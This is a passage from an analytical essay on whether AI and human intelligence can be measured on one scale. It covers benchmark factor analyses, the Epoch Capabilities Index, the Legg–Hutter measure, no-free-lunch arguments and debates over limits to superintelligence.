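Even among people, g has no natural zero. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who defends g, points out that nobody can meaningfully call one person 40 percent smarter than another, because test scores show only how far each person is from the average. The comparison of a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein in *Plenty of Room Above Us* therefore needs evidence from outside IQ research. IQ tests could show that Einstein scored higher than the villager, but not how that gap compares with the gap between the villager and the mouse.

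## Whether the abilities of AI models form one quantity

Factor analysis requires only a table of test-takers and their scores, so researchers can apply it to AI models as easily as to people. The tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Almost every such study has found a positive manifold, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. In most of these studies, a single factor accounts for more of the variation in scores than g does among people. It is less clear what that factor measures, because models differ from one another in ways that people don't.

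### Studies of models as test-takers

The earliest studies disagreed about the number of factors (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues (including Andrew Conway, who helped develop process overlap theory) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. With so few models, the three factors fit the scores poorly by the usual statistical standards.

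A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. One factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. Krakauer notes that they preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the models seemed to rely on acquired knowledge and showed little sign of a separate ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

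Later samples gave even larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the share at 79 percent in a set of leading models. Random scores also produce a largest factor by chance, so the study tested whether each factor was larger than a size that random scores exceed only one time in twenty. The main factor was more than five times that size, and no second factor passed the test.

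A second number for each model can still be useful. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested how well researchers can predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. Predictions were most accurate when two numbers described each model, one for its general capability and one for the kinds of task at which it was relatively strong. Scores on 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first number.

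Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller first component, which explains about half the variance. This may be partly because its benchmarks were unusually varied, ranging from PhD-level science to video and the factory-building game Factorio. The second component separated models that were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, from models that were good with images and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was barely larger than chance would produce, but it matched Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and agents.

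### One ability or many improving together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once. Psychologists disagree about g in the same way.

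Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's work on programming had not also made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. This doesn't settle the question, because Claude's improvement could have come from separate work on mathematics.

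The difference matters for premise 4. In a deep world, developers can raise every ability, including those nobody has thought to test, by raising one. In a contingent world, models can still get better at everything, but each improvement needs its own data and effort, and models may lag far behind on tasks that developers neglect. One way to find out which world we are in would be to test models on something unlike anything in their training, but outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the training data contained.

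### Reasons the factor may be an artefact

A strong general factor could appear even if models had no general ability. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so two benchmarks will correlate in any sample that spans several years, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 percent of the variance in scores on school arithmetic problems and 72 percent on PhD-level science questions. If nothing except release date connected the two benchmarks, their correlation would be

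√(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58

To remove this effect, Krakauer calculated how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. Among 19 models that had taken the same five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. The time trend had therefore inflated the factor but did not account for all of it.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but it also warns that benchmarks whose results cover many years tend to correlate more strongly. Correlations were nearly as high between categories, such as mathematics and programming (0.68), as within them (0.79). Benchmark scores alone therefore give only modest evidence that models have a distinct mathematical ability.

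The factor could also reflect the size of the models. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. A model's parameter count predicted 47 percent of the variance in this factor, more than in any other factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size. A revised analysis treated size as a cause of ability and allowed for an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. It found two large factors instead of a single dominant one, with 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance, and a third with 14 percent.

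Two of the thesis's other results weaken this conclusion. The dominant factor broke up in almost the same way when the analysis included the S-shaped curve but left out size, so the curve seems to have caused most of the breakup. Allowing for size also reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the number of parameters explains only part of what the tasks have in common.

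A factor that reflected size would also be meaningful. Brain volume predicts only 6 to 8 percent of the variance in human intelligence, but models differ in size far more than brains do. The largest of the 29 models in the 2023 study had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. If larger models do better on most tasks, size probably improves many abilities at once, as Hoel expected when he compared AI systems with animals' brains, but the correlation can't show whether those abilities are a single ability.

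Krakauer names two more possible causes. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so models may do well on many benchmarks because they have learned more of the same material. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and can target them. A company with more money can target all of them, and the scores will rise together even if each improvement took separate work. Kearns points out that companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, which would make the available models an unrepresentative sample.

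### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He split the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
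| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The share was highest when most developers were improving their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. It was lowest after reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived. Krakauer interprets the fall as growing specialisation. In the last period, a second component seemed to separate models good at searching for solutions from models good at recalling facts.

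Four models are too few to show this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period to remove any relationship between the benchmarks, the first component still accounted for more than 64 percent of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, it would do so more often. A share of 64 percent is therefore compatible with a weaker general factor or with none. Krakauer accepts that the last sample is too small to test, and none of the larger samples contained a second factor bigger than chance would produce.

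The two middle periods provide better evidence of a decline. With PhD-level science questions added as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third. The models in each period were released within about a year of one another, so release date can't explain much of the fall. But each period had only seven models with all five scores.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs. After he subtracted the general component from the scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, as if models became good at one task at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone can produce this result. If five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general component, a model that is above its general level on some of them has to be below it on others. The ten correlations must then average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.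 The exceptions are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated positively with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that the two benchmarks in each pair depend on similar abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If models differ mainly along one dimension, a single number for each model should predict its benchmark scores fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI's current index uses 41 benchmarks. The formula is

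score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, is high if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

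A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Two models don't need to have taken the same benchmarks, as long as other models connect them. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took 3 and 4, a third that took 2 and 3 helps place both on the same scale.

Like g, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an easy benchmark, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI later changed the zero and the unit, and GPT-5 now scores 150.

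Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Their index predicted scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted at software engineering and worse on a test that used images. Google's models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering.

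### Adding people to the scale

A single scale works less well when it has to cover both people and models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave versions of three psychological tests to ten models and small groups of people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they relied on memory and 0.98 when they had a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them.

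The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Across the three tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the versions that people found harder.

Standard benchmarks show a similar mismatch. Ordinary people answer almost every question correctly on one test about simple physical scenes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, PhD-level science questions, highly educated people from other fields score 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do well on the science questions and badly on the physical scenes, so no single ranking of people and models can fit both results.

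An extension of the ECI from September 2026 gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. For abilities s_1 to s_4, the expected score is

score = f + (1 − f) × σ(w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + w_3 × s_3 + w_4 × s_4 − d)

Here f is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options, and d reflects the benchmark's difficulty. Each weight, w, measures how much the benchmark depends on one of the abilities. The abilities are compensatory, meaning a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory version, but the calculation did not settle on a solution.

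The researchers chose each axis's name by looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most. The table gives the best models' positions at the start of September 2026, using the solution that most runs of the calculation reached.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | probably above average adults, near skilled generalists, below experts |
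| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | specialist science questions, research-level mathematics | above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | long software tasks, freelance projects | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | older tests of general knowledge and common sense | below people, but no recent model has taken the main tests |

The second axis measures something narrower than its name suggests. Every model on it since 2023 ranks above all the groups of people, mainly because the benchmarks reward knowledge of many fields. On one chemistry benchmark, the best model scored 81 percent and chemistry PhDs scored 43 percent, but few chemists would conclude from this that the model was a better researcher.

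The index also has too little data, with only 6 percent of the possible scores, or about six for each test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and that a new model probably improves on its predecessor. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second makes the index weaker evidence that models have improved on all four axes.

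Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six, and both placements fitted the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models were still below average adults in fluid intelligence but were close to overtaking every group of people at agentic tasks. The placements differ partly because the human levels on the agentic axis depend on only a handful of measurements.

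Four axes predicted the scores left out of the calculation much better than one axis did. That is good evidence that describing people and models together takes more than one scale, but it doesn't show that there are exactly four abilities. With three axes, the runs again disagreed about what the axes were.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, offers an explanation for the mismatch. A general factor works among people because human brains are similar to one another, and among language models because the models are too, but a factor calculated from one group won't necessarily suit the other. Lewis suggests that a bat would find human eyesight astonishing and human sonar terrible.

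### How the curve creates the intervals

To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers need an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The ECI's intervals come from the curve in its formula, so it only appears to be an interval scale.

Suppose that two models take a benchmark with a slope of 1. One scores 27 percent and the other 88 percent. Rearranging the formula gives each model's distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

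C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −1.0

ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 2.0

The first model's ability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the second's is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. On this scale, an improvement from 50 to 88 percent is twice as large as one from 27 to 50 percent.

Those distances depend on the choice of curve as well as on the scores. On the logistic curve, going from 88 to 99 percent takes 2.6 units of capability, nearly as much as going from 27 to 88. If the score rose in a straight line with capability, the first improvement would be less than a fifth of the second, because it is 11 percentage points instead of 61. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 percent. Lewis points out that it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve, accounting for 86.4 percent of the variance in scores compared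 with 86.8 percent.

The choice of curve makes little difference to the overall shape of the ECI graph. Lewis found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks would look much the same. But rank is a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a company that released a hundred small upgrades would seem to have advanced much faster than one that released the same improvement all at once.

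Changes in the benchmarks are a bigger problem. The ECI assumes that all benchmarks follow the same curve, and the formula can only shift or stretch that curve for each one. Without this assumption, we can't tell from the scores whether progress has sped up or new benchmarks separate models more sharply.

This makes it hard to interpret the faster rise in the ECI that began in mid-2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Progress may really have accelerated, or the new benchmarks may have favoured what the new models did best. Lewis considers the evidence for the second explanation far from conclusive.

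### Steady and exponential progress

Another popular measure gives a very different impression of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen in a roughly straight line. Yet Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts one into the other fairly accurately:

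time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The best models' capability, C, rose by about 0.55 units a year on the original ECI scale. According to the formula, that multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. The same progress therefore appears linear when measured by C and exponential when measured by time horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If the time horizon were proportional to ability, that single upgrade would have added more ability than all previous AI research combined, an absurdly large gain. Lewis suggests that the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. In that case, a steady rise in ability would produce an exponential rise in time horizons.

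Some scales have meaningful units, but they measure something narrower. A model that answers half the questions on a mathematics test correctly has odds of 1 to 1 of getting one right, and a model that answers a third correctly has odds of 1 to 2. The first model's odds are twice as high, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics. Lewis compares this to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so thermometers that used them gave different readings until better theory and instruments provided a proper temperature scale. The same could happen for AI, but so far measures of its ability differ far more than the thermometers' readings did.

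### Claims that need only rank order

Changing the spacing of a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. Scores can therefore support the claim that one model is better than another, if the benchmark is reliable and tests the right ability. They can also show that models have improved since 2023, or that a model has overtaken chemists on a chemistry test. The positive manifold doesn't depend on the spacing either, since Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 uses only the models' ranks.

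Rank order can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress is speeding up. Forecasts can also depend on the choice of scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. The four-axis index team extended recent trends and predicted that the best models would match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. Those dates could change if the scale spaced the same scores differently.

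A ranking also can't show how far a machine is above people. If a program beats every mathematician on a test, it ranks first whether it is slightly or vastly better. Judging the gap takes other evidence, such as which unsolved problems the program can solve, how long it takes or how much people will pay for its work. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary because they measure something people care about, but they also depend on many things besides a model's ability.

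People can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger without a unit of measurement. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than that between Iceland and the United States. The claim that a mouse is further from a village idiot than the village idiot is from Einstein could be true in the same rough way, but it would not show how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's.

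## Whether intelligence can increase without bound

Premise 4 also requires that intelligence can increase beyond the human level. Three limits could prevent that: the measure could have a highest possible score, tasks could have a best possible performance, or improvement could stop before reaching it. On a 20-word spelling test, for example, nobody can score more than 20, however many other words they know. A longer test would remove that limit, but someone who can spell every English word still couldn't get better at spelling. Most students stop improving long before that point because the remaining words are rare and hard to remember.

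### The Legg–Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to define intelligence for any possible mind has a highest possible score. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. An agent's intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

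Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.

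Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is best. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth number is 58. Since intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should also reward agents that prefer simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

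By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very little intelligence. It earns a high reward in chess, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and almost no reward in other environments. A simple program that remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

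The measure, Υ, is a single number, as premise 4 requires, but it can't exceed 1, because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computable agents can come as close to its score as you like, for instance by storing AIXI's first moves in an enormous table.

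Even if intelligence scores have a maximum, people could be far below it. Whether there is a maximum also depends on how the scale is defined. If the maximum is 0.9, dividing each agent's score by its distance from the maximum turns scores of 0.45, 0.81 and 0.891 into 1, 9 and 99. The new scale has no upper limit, although the agents and their order are the same. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the ranking doesn't determine how far apart the scores are.

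The measure also leaves out how long an agent thinks. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent acts. A machine that made the same choices as a person a million times faster would have the same Υ, though it could do a person's lifetime of thinking in less than an hour.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program describing chess might take only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for the game, but thousands in another. Legg and Hutter's K therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs.

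The choice of machine can change which agent scores higher. A program that translates one machine's language into another's adds only a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But here each bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and another does the reverse. If the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the maze expert scores 0.228 and the card player 0.053. On a machine where the card game takes 2 bits and the maze takes 5, the card player scores 0.228 and the maze expert 0.053.

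Leike and Hutter proved that this can happen to almost any ranking. They designed machines that give most of the weight to an environment in which the agent gets no further reward once it departs from a particular behaviour. Agents that stick to that behaviour score close to the maximum, whatever it is, even if it is doing nothing. A version of AIXI built for one of these machines can score close to the minimum on an ordinary one.

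These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing how easily different machines can simulate each other, but he showed that this method cannot identify one. Another idea is to accept only machines whose languages translate easily into a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

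Even with a sensible reference machine, the highest-scoring agent may not be the best at anything people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. AIXI begins with no knowledge of roads or pedestrians, so a passenger would be much safer with Google's driving software, even though that software would do worse in most other environments. The Legg–Hutter measure defines intelligence as one number for all minds, but that number may not match what people mean by intelligence or predict much about success on Earth.

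### No free lunch

Some critics argue that no mind could be better than people at everything, because improving at some problems means getting worse at others. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

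For example, a program might see two symbols, each either 0 or 1, and have to guess a third. Of the eight possible sequences, each opening pair continues with 0 in one and with 1 in another, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly four. Across all eight, guessing that a pattern will continue works no better than guessing that it will break.

The theorems prove that no mind is best when every possible problem counts equally. But if 000 and 111 come up more often than the other sequences in the example, a program that expects repetition will win. The real world has many such regularities. Objects that were solid yesterday are usually solid today, and an animal that learns from experience does better than one that assumes the opposite of whatever it has seen. So the theorems don't rule out a mind that is better than ours at every problem we are likely to meet.

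Erik Hoel accepts this point but thinks a looser principle still holds. His 2023 article set out the brain-size argument, but he had already argued that superintelligence is impossible in a 2017 essay, later updated for The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks readers to imagine an organism fitter than every living species in that species' own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such an organism is easy to define but can't exist, because adapting to one environment usually makes a species less suited to others. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds, so specialists will always beat a general intelligence at their own tasks. He also cites a study in which no game-playing program did well across a range of video games.

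In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also doubt that a general mind is a useful goal, and they question whether even humans are truly general.

In the main reply to Hoel's essay, a commenter argues that a mind can improve at many things together, since people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be far from that limit. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast a machine can move, but cars are much faster than people. The commenter adds that software can reorganise itself for each task, which an animal's body can't do.

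The positive correlations among AI models' benchmark scores support the reply, since frequent trade-offs would tend to make those correlations negative. In his update, Hoel conceded that single programs could now do many tasks well and said he expected human-level general AI in his lifetime, but he still thought true superintelligence was impossible. His principle may still apply to much more capable machines. But a company could keep a separate specialist program for each task and have another program choose between them, so even a strict trade-off within each program would not limit the whole system.

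### Chollet's conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of abstract reasoning, thinks human intelligence may already be close to its upper limit. In posts from March 2026, quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he called intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference.

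The idea goes back to the formal definition that Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed. He wanted a measure that could compare machines with each other and with people, and skill alone wouldn't do, because developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge or by training it on more examples. His definition instead measures how efficiently a system learns. In simplified form,

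intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

with the result averaged over a range of tasks. *chollet general intelligence test*, a set of notes on the definition, points out what follows when two systems master the same task equally well. The one that started with less knowledge is the more intelligent.

A guessing game shows why such a ratio has a limit. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and the other asks yes-or-no questions until she knows it. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so no strategy can average fewer than 10 questions. A player who averages 12 can therefore improve by only two questions, while one who tries the numbers one at a time averages about 500 and could become 50 times as efficient. We can't tell from the existence of a limit whether people are close to it, like the player who needs 12 questions, or far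 from it, like the one who needs 500.

Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the limit. He also expects machines to think faster and have perfect memories, but he doesn't count speed or memory as intelligence. He argues that people can get most of the same benefits from tools.

People learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, but this shows only that they learn more efficiently than today's machines. The best possible learner might be far more efficient than both. Differences between people are also hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim. If one student understands a method after two examples and another with the same background needs 20, the second has at most a tenth of the best possible efficiency on that task. The claim may hold for the most able people, or for tasks that everyone finds easy, such as recognising a face. To test it more widely,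 researchers would need to calculate the best possible performance on a range of realistic tasks and compare people's performance with it.

Towell makes a related objection in his blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He agrees with Chollet that efficient learning has an optimum, but argues that the optimum depends on the problems to be solved. Evolution fitted people to problems that our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a short series of steps. People could therefore be close to the optimum for those problems and far from it for others.

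Towell also thinks tools can't make up for a small working memory. A notebook can hold 500 facts, but a person can consider only about seven of them at once. Seven facts form 21 pairs and 500 form 124,750, and some patterns depend on many facts together. His example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of parts interact, and scientists had failed for decades to predict it reliably.

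People can sometimes find patterns in many facts by taking them one by one. If a light comes on only when an even number of eight switches are up, you can't tell whether it is on from any seven of them, but you can by counting how many of the eight are up. Discovering such a rule takes longer than applying it, though, and AlphaFold is good evidence that people had been far from the best possible performance on at least one important problem, predicting protein structures.

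In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) pictures intelligence very differently from Chollet. He places Einstein and a village idiot almost side by side on a long scale because their brains have nearly the same design, and he adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. But similar designs can perform very differently, and a small improvement in design could take a mind most of the way to an optimum. Yudkowsky's picture therefore doesn't refute Chollet's, and neither author has measured how far above Einstein the scale goes.

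### Tasks with a best possible performance

Even if a mind could keep getting more intelligent, it would eventually stop improving at some tasks. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up. With fair coins, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of none and two are a quarter each. A player who always guesses one therefore wins half the time, and a more intelligent player can't do better. If the coins are biased, an observant player can win more often by learning the bias, but after that she can't improve further.

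Many board games also have a limit on how well they can be played. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts on the standard 64-square board ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A program that plays perfectly can't get any better, although it can still beat people who make mistakes. Chess must have a best strategy too, since the number of possible games is finite, but nobody has found it. Computers have been far better than the world champion for years, so the limit in chess is well above the human level. In noughts and crosses, even a child can learn to play perfectly. We can therefore infer little about how much better than people a machine could be at a task just from knowing that the task has a limit.

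Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, uses chess to ask whether superintelligence might be bounded. The program AlphaZero plays chess at a superhuman level, but people can mostly follow its games. If most of the world were like this, a superintelligent machine would make better decisions than people, but not incomprehensible ones.

Forecasting has a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If the first measurement is off by 0.1 degrees, the forecast lasts for 10 days. Halving that error adds only two days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast to about 30 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the original instruments may be able to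 make full use of the 10 days, but can't forecast beyond them.

According to Noahpinion, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many human affairs are similar. They argue that trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple software. If machines gained a large lead over the best teams, the limit would have to be higher than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

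A small advantage near a limit can still be worth a lot. Someone who is right about 51 percent of even-money bets can expect to make £20,000 from 10,000 bets of £100, while someone who is right half the time can expect to break even.

Prediction is also only one use of intelligence. Nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, but an engineer can design a roof to withstand any likely weather. And some tasks have no best possible performance. Mathematics has infinitely many theorems and no hardest one, so a better mathematician can always find something new to prove.

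The computer scientist Hector Zenil defines superintelligence in a way that takes these limits into account. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a superintelligent system as one that picks out the key features of data flawlessly and predicts whatever is predictable. By this definition, superintelligence has an upper limit, and a machine that reached it still couldn't predict the toss of a fair coin. Zenil thinks people can't reach that limit.

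### Whether a mind could differ in kind

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more radical reason to doubt that machines could far surpass us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, machines could think faster and remember more, but they couldn't find an explanation that people could never understand.

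Deutsch's argument builds on a result in the theory of computing. A general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, if it has enough time and memory. An old home computer could in principle run the newest AI model, though very slowly. Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in the same sense, and that people can also create new explanations without limit. A mind either has this ability or lacks it. On this view, chimpanzees lack it, people have it, and there is no higher level for a machine to reach.

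Bostrom disagrees in *Superintelligence*, where he distinguishes a mind that does what people do but much faster from a "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. He points out that other animals lack some of our mental abilities, such as complex language, and would not gain them with more time. People may likewise lack abilities that we would find hard to imagine.

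The theory of computing doesn't settle the dispute, because a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Someone with a pencil could run a language model by hand. For a model with 50 billion parameters, producing one token takes about 100 billion operations, or about 3,200 years at one operation a second, and the person could finish without knowing what the text was about. Deutsch would answer that understanding comes from good explanations, which let people skip nearly all the steps. That is often true, but he has not shown that every truth has an explanation short enough to follow in a human lifetime.

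Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could become a useful test, because computers have checked every step but, according to James Maynard, no human fully understands it yet. If mathematicians come to understand it, as Deutsch would expect, it will be one more example of an idea that was harder to find than to understand. If they don't, that will be some evidence for Bostrom, though they might just need more time.

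The dispute matters less to the brain-size argument than it seems. If Deutsch is right, a machine could still do in a day what takes a person a thousand years, and someone with an ordinary lifespan couldn't keep up. Bostrom himself thinks either kind of superintelligence could eventually build the other. Deutsch's view does rule out a machine to which people would permanently be what chimpanzees are to us.

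### Self-improvement and its arithmetic

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without specifying how much each improvement would add, and the total gain could vary widely depending on those amounts.

Suppose a machine starts at 100 on some scale and the first round of redesign adds 10 points. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Their total is 19.4 after five rounds and never reaches 20, so the machine improves forever but stays below 120. If each round instead adds 10 percent of the current level, the machine reaches 259 after 10 rounds, about 11,700 after 50 and nearly 1.4 million after 100.

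Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If successive rounds of improvement add 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, so that round n adds 10/n, the total eventually passes any number, but slowly, reaching 29 after 10 rounds, 52 after 100 and 75 after 1,000. Even when there is a ceiling, it can be high. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is 99 percent of the one before, the total approaches 1,000. Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling, and how high it is, therefore depends on how fast they diminish.

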